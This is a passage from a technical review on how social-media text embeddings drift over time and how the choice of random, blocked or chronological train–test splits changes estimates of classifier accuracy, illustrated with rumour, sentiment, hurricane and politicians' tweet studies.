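For social media, the evidence is older and smaller in scale. In *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, Müller and Salathé (2020) collected tweets about vaccines from 2018 to 2020 and computed a vector for each with a version of BERT that they had not trained on these tweets. They grouped the tweets into overlapping periods of about a year and compared the mean vectors. The means moved further apart over time, and those of the first and last periods were the least similar. Neighbouring periods shared up to three quarters of their tweets, which in itself makes their means similar. The vectors of tweets that annotators had labelled as negative about vaccines changed faster than those of positive tweets. The vectors changed most in 2018 and 2020, when classifiers trained on the tweets also lost the most accuracy.

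### Recovering dates from embeddings

If embeddings drift in a consistent direction, it should be possible to tell roughly when someone wrote a text from its vector. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, tested this without training a model. They took a few early and a few late texts, subtracted the early vectors from the late ones and added up the differences:

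d = Σ (late text − early text)

They then ranked the other texts by how closely their vectors pointed in the direction d. They tested this on American presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, using three early and three late speeches to find d. One commercial embedding model's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.79 with the true order, meaning it put about 90% of all pairs of speeches in the right order. OpenAI's ada-002 reached 0.59, or about 80% of pairs.

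The method also worked on a newspaper's world news from May 2020 to October 2025, with each day's articles averaged into one vector. It was more accurate when the early and late examples were close to the dates in question. It ordered days between the examples well but could not reliably place days after the last example or before the first. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects what people were writing about in a particular period rather than a general axis of time. They could still recover dates after hiding years, events and people's names, but they describe this result as preliminary.

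Neither this study nor the one by Thomas and colleagues used social-media posts. If the same limit applies to posts, a developer who measures the drift from 2020 to 2024 cannot assume that posts from 2026 will continue along the same line.

### Why drift does not predict lost accuracy

In the worked example, moving the mean vector by 1 lowers accuracy by 10 points or not at all, depending on the direction. The two largest losses that a new threshold cannot repair occur when the mean does not move. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026) found signs that changes in terminology in legal texts can similarly make labels ambiguous even when the documents' vectors stay close to the old ones.

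Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so movement in most directions has little effect on any one head. With 768 dimensions, a movement in a random direction typically has only about 1/√768, or 4%, of its length along the head's direction. In the worked example, a random movement of 10 would shift both classes by about 0.36 and lower accuracy by 1.5 points, much less than a movement of 1 along the head's direction would.

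Real drift is not random, however. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained models on school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts and tested them on later years. The models that were most accurate on data from the training period tended to lose accuracy fastest. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the models' reliance on specific features that separated the classes well but often changed the most. A head trained on such features would point in the direction where drift is greatest.

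Even when the mean has moved along the head's direction, the movement does not show which correction to make. In the worked example, the mean rises both when the two classes move and when label 1 becomes more common, but the threshold has to go up in the first case and down in the second. When the label proportions reverse, the mean rises by 0.67. Raising the threshold by the same amount would reduce accuracy from 79.9% to 65.6%, while lowering it by that amount would bring accuracy back to 85.5%.

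Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TARDIS*, found the same pattern in real data. They adjusted the internal vectors of T5, a small language model, without retraining it. To each later text's vector they added α times the difference between the later and the earlier mean:

new vector = old vector + α × (later mean − earlier mean)

A positive α pushes the vectors further in the direction they have drifted, which resembles lowering the threshold in the worked example. A negative α moves them back. Shin and colleagues resampled the data to separate changes in label proportions from changes in vocabulary. Positive values helped when label proportions changed, and negative values helped when vocabulary changed. For politicians' tweets, where the balance of parties had changed greatly, they used validation data to choose α = 3, and average accuracy rose from 69.4% to 71.7%. For news articles with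 constant label proportions, they chose α = −2, and accuracy rose from 78.5% to 79.0%. The news results were quite different when the experiment was repeated with GPT-2, another language model, so which sign of α helps may depend on the model.

Direct comparisons of drift and accuracy have given mixed results. *Time Matters* (2024) measured both in biomedical texts and found them correlated for hospital records and for identifying biomedical names, but less so for answering questions. In Müller and Salathé's vaccine tweets, a classifier trained on tweets up to August 2018 lost accuracy at first but had returned to its initial score in autumn 2019, although the tweets had not returned to their 2018 position. They note that a debate can become easier to classify if it polarises. In the worked example, moving each class 0.5 further from the other would raise accuracy to 93.3% without moving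 the overall mean.

Chang and colleagues tried to predict accuracy on later Amazon reviews from embedding distances. They worked out how distance was related to errors in the training year and applied that relation to later years. The fine-tuned model's distances had been very good at picking out individual errors, but predictions based on them were off by 2.4 times as much as predictions that accuracy would stay the same. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 points.

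## Random splits, splits by time and what each one measures

A developer has to test a classifier on labelled posts to find out how much accuracy it has lost, because drift in the embeddings does not show this. The score depends on how the posts are divided between the training and test sets. Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, describe random splits as the default practice in machine learning and warn that they tend to place similar examples in both sets. A classifier can then score well on the test set partly by memorising the training set.

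### What a random split lets through

A held-out score is an unbiased estimate only if the test posts are independent of the training posts. Karimi, Yin and Baum (2015), in *Evaluation Methods for Statistically Dependent Text*, gave three reasons why tweets are not independent. First, people post about an event such as a flood for a few days and then stop, so a random split may test a classifier on tweets from the first hours of a flood after training it on tweets from the middle. Second, tweets share wording, such as the hashtag #CycloneEvan, and a classifier that has learned what the hashtag means can recognise those tweets from the hashtag alone. Third, people repost each other's tweets with small changes or none.

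Near-copies are common even in carefully labelled collections. In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) looked for them in four collections of posts labelled as rumours or non-rumours. They counted two posts as similar if the texts differed by no more than about 20 characters, or two to three English words. With random splits, 14% to 31% of test posts had a similar post in the training set, compared with 2% to 7% when all the test posts were later than the training posts.

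Posts by the same author are also linked. A classifier trained on politicians' tweets could learn that one senator's sign-off means "Democrat", which would not help it classify a new senator's tweets. Similarly, *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) warns that a model may learn to identify users rather than signs of a mental health condition. It cites earlier research in which having the same authors in the training and test sets raised scores by 5 to 10 points, though the task in that research was to identify authors.

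### Five kinds of split

| Split | Division of the posts | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Ignores dates and authors | Accuracy on more posts from the same period, events and authors |
| Author-disjoint | Keeps all posts by one author on the same side | Accuracy on new authors in the same period |
| Blocked | Cuts the period into consecutive blocks and tests on each in turn, training on all the others | Accuracy on an unseen stretch of time, with training posts from before and after it |
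| Chronological | Puts every test post after every training post | Accuracy after one deployment date |
| Rolling | Repeats the chronological split with several cut dates | How accuracy after deployment varies with the date |

Developers can combine a chronological split with a split by author, so that no author appears in both the training and test sets, to estimate accuracy on later posts by new authors. They can also use random or blocked splits for cross-validation, dividing the posts into, say, ten parts, testing on each part after training on the other nine, and averaging the scores.

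A chronological split still has related posts on either side of the cut if an event is under way on that date. Karimi and colleagues therefore describe a version with a gap. For a cut date t* and a gap of length h,

training posts: date ≤ t* − h
test posts: date > t*

and the developer discards the posts in between.

### Disaster tweets

Karimi and colleagues tried several splits on 6,580 tweets from December 2010 to December 2012, which annotators had labelled as about a disaster or not. The classifier was a support vector machine, then a standard method, and used words and hashtags as input rather than embeddings. Its accuracy was 92.8% in random ten-fold cross-validation, 80.1% when tested on the last tenth of the tweets, and 77.5% with a 20-day gap added before the test tweets. The researchers had already removed explicit retweets, so these did not cause the differences.

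The choice of split also changed which classifier looked best. Another version of the classifier received the number of hashtags in a tweet but not the hashtags themselves. Its accuracy was lower in random cross-validation (87.9%) but higher on later tweets with the gap (81.6%). A plausible reason is that particular hashtags identify past disasters, while the habit of adding hashtags carries over to new ones. Of the seven versions compared, the most accurate in random cross-validation was second worst on later tweets. The later test set had only 658 tweets, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the order of the closest versions is uncertain. The fall from 93% to below 80% is far too large to be due to sampling error.

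Another test used the tweets that had the fewest similar tweets in the collection, regardless of date. Accuracy was 89.7%, nearly as high as with random splits. Most of these isolated tweets were easy to classify because they were not about disasters, so testing on dissimilar posts cannot replace testing on later ones.

### Four rumour collections

Mu and colleagues list 20 studies from 2020 to 2022 that evaluated rumour detection with random splits. They tested rumour detection on the four most popular datasets with random and chronological splits, using 70% of the posts for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The table gives the macro-F1 of a fine-tuned BERT.

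| Collection | Posts used | Random | Chronological | Chronological within each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | about 740 | 87.9 | 52.9 | 52.8 |
| Twitter 16 | about 410 | 91.5 | not possible | 47.2 |
| PHEME (Twitter) | about 5,800 | 84.8 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| Weibo (Chinese) | about 4,700 | 91.2 | not possible | 87.5 |

The two smallest collections have about as many rumours as non-rumours, so random guessing would score about 50. BERT did little or no better than that on their later posts. An encoder pretrained on tweets did not solve the problem. Its score on Twitter 15 fell from 90.4 to 57.4. All these encoders are newer than the collections, so their pretraining data may include text about some of the events, and the chronological scores may still be too high.

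The last column comes from sorting the posts within each label by date and testing on the latest fifth of each group. This keeps the label proportions the same in training and testing. With a plain chronological split of Twitter 15, rumours made up 55% of the training posts but 35% of the test posts. Scores are similar under the two chronological splits, so the change in proportions does not explain the fall in scores.

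In Twitter 16 and Weibo, the rumours and non-rumours come from different periods, so no single cut date works. A random split inflates accuracy especially in these datasets, because a classifier can use the topics of each period as clues to the label. Splitting each label by date separately can make accuracy look too low. If all the rumours came first, for example, the latest rumours would be closer in date to the earliest non-rumours than to the rumours in the training set. The low score on Twitter 16 may therefore partly reflect how its compilers collected the posts.

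Near-copies explain little of the difference in accuracy between random and chronological splits. In one random split of Twitter 15, BERT correctly labelled all 35 test posts that had a similar post in training, but it also correctly labelled 102 of the other 114 (89%). In the chronological split, it correctly labelled 85 of 148 (57%). In the other three collections, leaving out the near-copies lowers accuracy on the random test set by only about one point. Most of the random split's advantage must come from something that character comparison does not detect, such as posts about the same story in different words. Removing duplicates before splitting at random therefore leaves most of that advantage in place.

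### Sentiment in 13 languages

In *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*, Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues (2018) compared splits on nearly 1.5 million tweets in 13 European languages, the largest such comparison on social media. Native speakers labeled each tweet as negative, neutral or positive. For each language, the researchers trained one model on the first 10,000 tweets, another on the first 20,000, and so on, and tested each on the tweets that came next, up to 10,000. This produced 138 models with known scores on later tweets. They then asked how well a developer could have estimated each score from the training tweets alone.

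They compared six procedures. Three were forms of cross-validation, one random and two blocked. The other three were forms of sequential validation, a rolling split in which each training set comes immediately before its test set. Performance was measured with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. Confusing negative with positive counts four times as much as confusing either with neutral. The table gives the median error of each estimate, and a plus sign means the procedure overestimated the later score. F1 here is the average for the negative and positive classes and ranges from 0 to 1.

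| Procedure | Error in alpha | Error in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | +0.046 | +0.030 |
| Blocked, equal label proportions | +0.009 | +0.008 |
| Blocked, label proportions not equalised | +0.013 | +0.016 |
| Sequential, 9:1 training to test, 20 samples | −0.020 | −0.013 |
| Sequential, 9:1, 10 samples | −0.023 | −0.009 |
| Sequential, 2:1, 10 samples | −0.031 | −0.013 |

Blocked cross-validation was significantly more accurate than random cross-validation. The best blocked and best sequential procedures did not differ significantly in the size of their errors. Results varied a lot between languages. Random cross-validation overestimated alpha by 0.206 for Albanian, where the annotations were poor, but underestimated it by 0.010 for English.

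Sequential validation probably underestimates because each of its models trains on only part of the available tweets, while the final model trains on all of them. The procedure with the smallest share of training tweets had the largest error in alpha, which fits this explanation. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) separates the effect of time from that of training size by adding a control with training sets as small as the rolling split's, but with the data in random order. The difference between the two scores is the effect of time.

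Mozetič and colleagues tested support vector machines that used words, not embeddings. The later tweets immediately followed the training tweets, so the results do not show which procedure best predicts accuracy several years ahead. Blocked cross-validation would probably predict it less well, because most of its models train on tweets from both before and after the test block. The researchers did not account for retweets and replies that connected tweets across the cut, which probably made all the scores somewhat too high.

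### Two Reddit studies from 2026

A random split can be reasonable if the research question is not about the future. In *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals*, Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 788,873 Reddit posts from 2021 to 2023 would go viral. Their model combined embeddings of each post with a list of Wikipedia articles that had suddenly gained readers in the previous week. They split the posts at random, with the same mix of years and labels in each part. They justify this by saying they wanted to know whether a post's fit with public attention at the time helps to explain its success, not whether past trends predict future ones.

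The defence is sound for that question, but the scores don't predict how well the model would do on posts from later years. Most of the improvement came from a vector that the model learned for each year. Adding it raised the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, from 0.343 to 0.355, and the full model reached 0.358. A model trained on posts from 2021 to 2023 has no such vector for 2024. The random split also puts posts about the same news story in both the training and test sets. The researchers could have avoided most of this overlap, without changing their question, by assigning whole weeks from each year to training or testing.

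*Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) used the earlier posts of 6,337 ordinary Reddit users to predict who would later post in a mental health community. It compared cross-validation in which no user appeared in both the training and test sets with a split by time, which trained on users whose first post was before 2022 and tested on users who started later. The score is the probability that, of two users, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who posts in such a community sooner, so guessing gives 0.5.

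| What the model used | New users, all years | Later users |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.763 | 0.717 |
| MentalBERT embeddings | 0.758 | 0.680 |
| Activity, such as number of posts | 0.797 | 0.846 |
| Word frequencies and activity | 0.823 | 0.856 |

MentalBERT is a version of BERT adapted to mental health text, and the researchers kept its weights frozen. Scores fell more with its embeddings than with simple word frequencies, while activity became a better predictor. A developer who saw only the first column would have expected all four models to keep their scores.

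Language change may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Cross-validation trained on about 5,070 users at a time, while the later test trained on only 3,343, so less training data may account for part of it. The split also uses the date each user started rather than the date of each post, so someone who joined in 2021 may have contributed posts from 2025 to the training set. Ahmed and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on users who started later, whose posts were not necessarily written after the training posts.

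### Making a chronological split

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of problems in evaluating language systems, suggests chronological splits as one safeguard. A developer can make such a split from dated, labelled posts.

1. **Sort the posts by date of posting.** The dates of collection or annotation may be much later. Note the encoder's pretraining period as well, in case it overlaps with the test period.
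2. **Choose the cut date, and a gap if posts cluster around events.** Karimi and colleagues chose 20 days because they assumed that discussion of most events would end within three weeks.
3. **Remove near-duplicates across the cut.** Compare each test post with the training posts, by edit distance or by the similarity of their embeddings, and set aside the test posts that have a close match.
4. **Set aside validation posts from before the test period.** Also keep a random part of the training period for a reference score. Holzinger and Colletti kept 30% of each period for this purpose, and measured the loss in later periods from that score.
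5. **Fix every setting, then score the test posts once.** Repeated testing turns the test set into a second validation set.
6. **Report the score for each month or year, with the number of posts and the label proportions.** An average of 75% could mean a steady 75%, or 85% in the first year and 65% in the second.

The third step has a drawback, because some old rumours come back and a deployed classifier will have to classify them again. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), which compares splits for predicting how widely items will spread on Twitter, Weibo and elsewhere, keeps items that are active on both sides of the cut because a real forecaster would also encounter them. Reporting the score with and without the near-duplicates shows how much the classifier depends on them.

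Monthly accuracy scores are reliable only if each month has enough test posts. At an accuracy of 80%, a month with 200 test posts has a standard error of 2.8 points even if the posts are independent, so a fall of three points from one month to the next could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing validation posts

Developers use validation posts to decide when to stop training, where to set the classification threshold and which version of a model to keep. When the test set comes from a later period, they can draw these posts at random from the training years or take them from the last months before the test period begins.

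Choosing validation posts at random leaves most of the newest posts for training. But the validation posts then share events and authors with the training posts, so they can favour a model that memorises them, just as a random test set does. The developer may therefore choose the wrong model, although the final score is still sound because it comes from later posts. Validating on the last months before the test period is more like the real test, but it removes the newest posts from training. *Time to Split* (2025) describes the same trade-off for systems that recommend products. A common compromise is to choose the settings using those last months, then retrain on all posts from before the test period.

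Evidence from tables of numbers and categories, rather than posts, suggests that both concerns are real. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) found that the data closest to the test period were more useful for training than for choosing a model. It proposes training on the newest data and validating on older data that are about as far in time from the training period as the test data are. This method and random validation improved average performance by similar amounts over an ordinary chronological validation set, but random validation increased the variation in scores by 154%, compared with only 17% for the proposed method. Nobody has shown that validating on older data works equally well for social-media posts, where the direction of time may matter more.

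A developer would not have validation posts from the test year when deploying the classifier. Agarwal and Nenkova therefore took their validation posts from the training period, setting aside 20% of each period. They point out that several earlier studies had used posts from the test year. In their own experiments, doing so sometimes exaggerated the gain from retraining on newer posts, though they did not publish the figures.

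This could happen, for example, if a researcher tunes the retrained model on posts from the test year but the old model on posts from its own year. Any benefit of the tuning then looks like a benefit of the new training posts. That benefit can be large. In one of the earlier worked examples, a new threshold alone raised accuracy by about 10 points. Even if the researcher tunes both models on the test year, a developer could not have obtained either score at the time.

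### Several test sets

A chronological split gives one score for one later period, and that period may be unusual. Karimi and colleagues point out that a single score gives no way to judge how reliable it is. When they used blocked cross-validation with gaps on the disaster tweets, average accuracy was 81.8%, but the standard deviation between blocks was 14.6 points, compared with 0.9 for random cross-validation. They recommend testing on several large sets from separate periods, all after the training period.

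Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, reached a similar conclusion from seven language tasks. They compared scores from different splits of one dataset with scores on new samples from similar sources. To make the samples comparable, they calculated how much of the error of random guessing each model removed:

r = (p_model − p_guessing) / (1 − p_guessing)

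In a task of detecting swapped words, BERT removed 81% of the error with random splits but only 45% on new samples. In predicting emojis in tweets, where the new sample came from a single later day, the figures were 12.5% and 9.1%. The researchers also made deliberately difficult splits. Testing on the longest tweets gave 19.6%, a larger overestimate than the random split gave, while testing on a cluster of tweets unlike the training tweets gave −4.0%, which is worse than guessing. Across all the tasks, difficult splits came closer than random splits to the scores on new samples, but they could overestimate or underestimate those scores.

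Søgaard and colleagues prefer several independent test sets, and recommend difficult splits only when such sets are unavailable. The choice of test data can affect which system scores higher. With random splits, a program that labels parts of speech scored 0.962, and 0.952 after they removed its final layer. On new text, the version without that layer scored slightly higher, at 0.930 against 0.927.

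The case for several periods also follows from a simple calculation. Suppose accuracy varies between periods with a standard deviation of σ, and a developer labels N posts spread evenly over K periods. If a is the average accuracy and the periods are independent, the variance of the estimate is about

σ² / K + a(1 − a) / N

If accuracy averages a = 80% and varies between periods with a standard deviation of σ = 5 points, an estimate of average accuracy from 2,000 posts in one period has a standard error of 5.1 points. Spreading the same 2,000 posts over four periods reduces it to 2.7 points. Labelling more posts from the single period would barely reduce the error, because nearly all of it comes from the choice of period. If accuracy is falling steadily, the developer should report each period's score rather than the average.

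### New topics and harder posts

The main objection to chronological splits is that later posts may also cover different topics or be harder to classify, so a lower score does not prove that the classifier has become outdated. Agarwal and Nenkova accept that it is hardly possible to separate a change of time from a change of topic, even when all the data come from one source. They warn that comparisons with a single test year are especially risky. For instance, tweets mentioned more names after Twitter raised its length limit, so a test on 2018 alone could have made retraining look more useful than it usually is.

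The objection is strong for PHEME, one of the rumour collections, which covers nine breaking news events. Mu and colleagues also trained BERT on all but one event and tested it on the remaining one, regardless of date. Its macro-F1 was 70.7, compared with 73.7 for the chronological split and 84.8 for random splits. New events alone were therefore enough to cause a fall this large, and there is no sign that later dates added to it.

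Whether to include new events in the test depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants to know how accurate a classifier will be next year should include them, because next year will bring new events. Removing them to isolate the effect of time would give a score that the classifier won't get in practice. A researcher who wants to know why accuracy fell needs to separate the causes. Using training sets of equal size with equal label proportions rules out differences in size and label balance, and leaving out whole events gives a rough idea of how much new events matter. To find out whether the later posts are harder to classify, the researcher also needs a second model trained on labelled posts from the test period. If that model does just as badly, the age of the first model's training posts doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

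## Comparing old and new training data on the same test posts

In their study of eight tasks, Luu and colleagues compared models trained on labelled texts from other periods with a model trained on labelled texts from the test period. For each task, they scored all the models on the same test texts and used training sets of about the same size. Difficult test texts lower every model's score, so this comparison avoids mistaking a difficult test year for the effect of old training data.

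### Regret

Write S(a → b) for the score of a model trained on period a and tested on period b. Regret is the number of points a developer loses on period b by having labels from period a instead:

regret = S(b → b) − S(a → b)

Classifying politicians' tweets by party gives a clear example. The table shows macro-F1 for the first and last years.

| Labels from | Tested on 2015 tweets | Tested on 2020 tweets |
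|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

A developer who trained a model in 2015 and kept using it would have seen its score fall by 43.0 points. But even a model trained on 2020 tweets scored only 78.0 on tweets from 2020. The fall therefore has two parts:

S(a → a) − S(a → b) = [S(a → a) − S(b → b)] + [S(b → b) − S(a → b)]

43.0 = 13.4 + 29.6

Labels from 2020 would have recovered the 29.6 points of regret but not the other 13.4 points, which are the difference between the two same-year scores. That difference may have arisen because the 2020 tweets were harder to classify or because the 2020 training tweets were less useful.

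The two parts can also cancel out. Suppose a model scores 80 in both years, but a newly trained model would score 85 in the later year. The old model has not deteriorated, but its regret is 5 points because the later posts are easier and the old model has not benefited from that. Patterns like this explain how Agarwal and Nenkova could find that models did not always deteriorate, although more recent training data improved scores in every task.

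Testing models on the same posts does not remove every effect of difficulty. If half of a year's tweets contained no clue to the party, models could differ only on the other half, so regret would be smaller.

The same-year model also has an advantage that no deployed classifier has, because its training tweets discuss the same events as the test tweets. It may recognise individual politicians too, since Luu and colleagues do not report separating the training and test tweets by author. The 2015 model could benefit in the same way from politicians who tweeted in both years, but not from those who joined later. Regret therefore measures the gap between a model and an ideal. A developer who retrains every January will close only part of that gap, since by December the newest labels are almost a year old.

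### Eight tasks

Luu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on each period's labelled texts. Every fine-tuned model started from the same version of GPT-2, so differences between them come from the labelled texts, not from the age of the pretrained model. Each score below is the average of five runs. BERT and RoBERTa showed similar patterns in preliminary tests.

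The table compares models trained on the oldest labels with models trained on the newest, all tested on texts from the newest period. Scores are macro-F1, except for summaries, which use ROUGE-L, a measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary in the same order.

| Task | Years | Oldest labels | Newest labels | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a politician, from a tweet | 2015–2020 | 48.4 | 78.0 | 29.6 |
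| Type of a name in a tweet | 2014–2019 | 68.9 | 74.6 | 5.7 |
| Publisher of a news article | 2009–2016 | 52.4 | 88.2 | 35.8 |
| Main framing of a news article | 2009–2016 | 26.0 | 33.4 | 7.4 |
| Summary of a news article | 2009–2016 | 29.0 | 31.8 | 2.8 |
| Type of a scientific term | 1980–2016 | 57.2 | 72.5 | 15.3 |
| Conference that published an AI paper | 2009–2020 | 72.0 | 85.0 | 13.0 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 2013–2019 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 0.0 |

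The two Twitter tasks cover almost the same years, but regret is five times as large for parties as for names. The sentences around a name often reveal its type. One tweet in the collection mentions "my twin sister, Finola", and a model can classify Finola as a person without having seen the name before. Signs of party are less stable. The president was a Democrat in 2015 and a Republican in 2020, so criticism of the president probably pointed to opposite parties in the two years. Luu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the very low scores in both directions.

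Yelp reviewers, by contrast, seem to have praised and criticised restaurants in much the same way throughout. Models trained on older reviews were no less accurate than models trained on newer ones, so a gap of several years between training and testing does not always reduce accuracy.

### The temporal degradation score

Luu and colleagues trained on the periods in between as well, which gives a score for many pairs of training and test periods. They summarise these in a temporal degradation (TD) score. For each pair they calculate

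D(a → b) = −[S(a → b) − S(b → b)] × sign(a − b)

The sign is +1 if the training texts are newer than the test texts and −1 if they are older. D is thus the regret, with a minus sign for older training texts. For one test period b, the researchers plot D against the training period and fit a straight line by least squares. The score is the line's slope:

TD(b) = | Σₐ (D(a → b) − D̄)(a − ā) / Σₐ (a − ā)² |

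where D̄ and ā are averages over the training periods. The final TD score is the average over all test periods.

The following invented scores for a 2018 test set show why the sign matters.

| Training year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 70 | 78 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| Regret | 14 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| D | −14 | −6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Regret rises on both sides of 2018, so a straight line through the regrets would be almost flat, with a slope of −1. The values of D rise from left to right, and their slope is

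(2 × 14 + 1 × 6 + 1 × 4 + 2 × 10) / (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 58 / 10 = 5.8 points a year

In the real data, the TD score was highest for party affiliation, at 7.72 points a year, followed by news publishers at 5.46. It was 0.96 for names in tweets and 0.26 for Yelp ratings, the only task where the trend was not statistically significant. Even a small TD score can matter when competing systems are close. For news summaries the score was 1.38, while the top three systems on the public leaderboard were within one point of each other.

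A TD score is a rate, so it can be small even when the total loss is large. Scientific terms have a TD score of 0.67, but the abstracts span more than three decades, and models trained on the oldest were 15.3 points worse on the newest.

The score of 7.72 also averages losses on later and earlier tweets across all test years. The model trained on 2015 tweets lost 29.6 points on 2020 tweets, or 5.9 a year. The model trained on 2020 tweets lost 45.6 points on 2015 tweets, or 9.1 a year. A company that deploys a classifier needs the first figure, and a historian who applies a new classifier to an archive needs the second. Multiplying 7.72 by the number of years since training would not give either of them a good forecast.

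The TD score also doesn't show whether a loss keeps growing as the training and test years get further apart. Suppose regret is 5 points for every training year other than the test year, however distant. In a five-year example like the one above, D would be −5, −5, 0, 5 and 5, and the slope would be 3.0. A regret that grew by 3 points a year would give the same slope. The correlation between D and the training year doesn't clearly distinguish the two cases either, since it would be 0.95 in the first and 1 in the second. Luu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 for party affiliation and describe most of the losses as roughly linear.

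### The reversed balance of parties

If Democrats wrote two thirds of the 2020 tweets, a coin toss would score about 49 on them, so the 2015 model's score of 48.4 is no better than guessing. The model may still have learned something useful for classifying the 2020 tweets. Most of the tweets it trained on were Republican, but most of the 2020 tweets were Democratic. Some of its errors may come from this change, and a new threshold could correct them.

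An invented example shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose half of each party's 2020 tweets give no clue to the party, and the models classify the other half perfectly. Democrats write two thirds of the tweets. A model trained in 2020 labels all the unclear tweets Democratic and gets a macro-F1 of 77.8, almost the same as the real 78.0. An otherwise identical model from 2015 labels them Republican and gets 66.7. The outdated proportions would then cause 11 points of regret, a little over a third of the real 29.6. A real model may rely on the proportions more or less than this one.

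Results on the other tasks also suggest that a change in proportions is not the main cause of large losses. For news publishers, Luu and colleagues used equal numbers of articles from Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and regret was still 35.8 points. For media frames, the proportions changed considerably, but the TD score was only 0.98.

The collections of Alkhalifa and colleagues have equal label proportions in every year, which isolates other changes but leaves out the accuracy a deployed classifier would lose when the proportions shift. Luu and colleagues did not report the party results with equal proportions, so the exact share of the 29.6 points due to the changed balance is unknown.

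### Seventeen days of hurricane tweets

A gap of days can also cause regret. *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises* (Pramanick, Beck and colleagues, 2021) used about 22,000 tweets from 17 days around Hurricane Sandy's landfall in New York in 2012. Annotators had labelled each tweet as relevant or irrelevant to the storm.

The researchers divided the 17 days into two halves and set aside a random half of the later tweets for testing. They trained one BERT model only on tweets from the first half, and another on the same number of tweets from both halves, excluding the test tweets. F1 for relevant tweets was 81.2 for the first model and 87.7 for the second.

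They repeated the comparison on two collections covering 26 and 19 other crises and found average differences of 4.4 and 4.1 points. Many of these events had only about 1,000 tweets, so the result for any one event is uncertain.

Sharing authors with the test set is unlikely to explain the Sandy result, because both training sets probably included many of the people in the test set. The tweets' collectors identified people affected by the storm, then gathered their tweets from before, during and after it. Differences in label proportions are harder to rule out, because people probably wrote more about the storm's effects once it had arrived. The content also changed. In one tweet, "#irene" refers to an earlier hurricane, not a person.

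### Five Twitter tasks and ten encoders

Luu and colleagues replaced the whole training set when they changed its period. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, instead replaced part of it, as Pramanick and colleagues had done. Their "out-of-time" models trained only on tweets from before the test period. For the "in-time" models, they followed these steps:

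1. Divide the test tweets at random into four parts and hold one part back for scoring.
2. Add the other three parts to the older training tweets.
3. Draw a random sample of this pool, the same size as the out-of-time training set, and train on it.
4. Repeat with three samples for each held-back part, and average the scores.

This resembles what a developer does who adds new labels to an old collection, except that the total number of tweets stays the same. The in-time models still trained mostly on old tweets. If there are n older training tweets and m test tweets, the expected share from the test period is

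¾m / (n + ¾m)

For hate speech, n is 2,318 and m is 1,475, so the share is 32%. The table gives the share for each task and the average number of points that models lost when trained without tweets from the test period.

| Task | Test period | Training tweets | In-time share from test period | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 4–14 March 2015 | 2,318 | 32% | 4.5 |
| Finding names and their types (entity recognition) | September 2020 – August 2021 | 4,616 | 31% | 2.4 |
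| Checking what a name refers to (entity disambiguation) | August – November 2021 | 18,469 | 46% | 1.7 |
| Assigning topics | September 2020 – August 2021 | 4,585 | 22% | 0.8 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 2018 | 5,000 | 17% | −0.1 |

The loss is a drop in F1 for names and topics and in accuracy for the other tasks. Ushio and Camacho-Collados fine-tuned ten encoders on each task: the base and large versions of RoBERTa and BERTweet, five versions of TimeLM, and Bernice. All except RoBERTa had trained on tweets. Their pretraining text ended between February 2019 and December 2022, so these results are for an older generation of encoders. Ushio and Camacho-Collados, like Luu and colleagues, also tried encoders with more recent pretraining text, but these still needed recent labels.

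The length of the gap between the training and test periods does not explain the differences between tasks. For sentiment, the training tweets ended in 2016 and the test tweets began in 2018, but there was no loss in performance. For hate speech, the test period began the day after the training period ended, yet the loss was the largest of any task.

Ushio and Camacho-Collados suggest that the losses depend on names and events. People can usually express pleasure or anger in words that appear in the old training data, but a model needs information about a new celebrity to recognise them. Topic classification falls in between because some of its 19 topics involve famous people and television, while others involve family or food.

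This comparison is less certain because 17% of the in-time training tweets for sentiment came from the test period, compared with 46% for checking what names refer to. A small benefit from new labels would therefore have been harder to detect for sentiment. To reduce this problem, the researchers had already cut the sentiment training set from about 50,000 tweets to 5,000. Because only some of the in-time training tweets came from the test period, all the losses in the table probably understate regret, which compares old labels with a complete set of new ones.

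Entity recognition and topic classification are fairer to compare because they use the same collection of tweets from the same months. The tweets changed in the same way for both tasks, but the models lost three times as much F1 on entity recognition. The two tasks still differ somewhat in their in-time shares and the kind of F1 they use, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

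### Balancing the hate-speech labels

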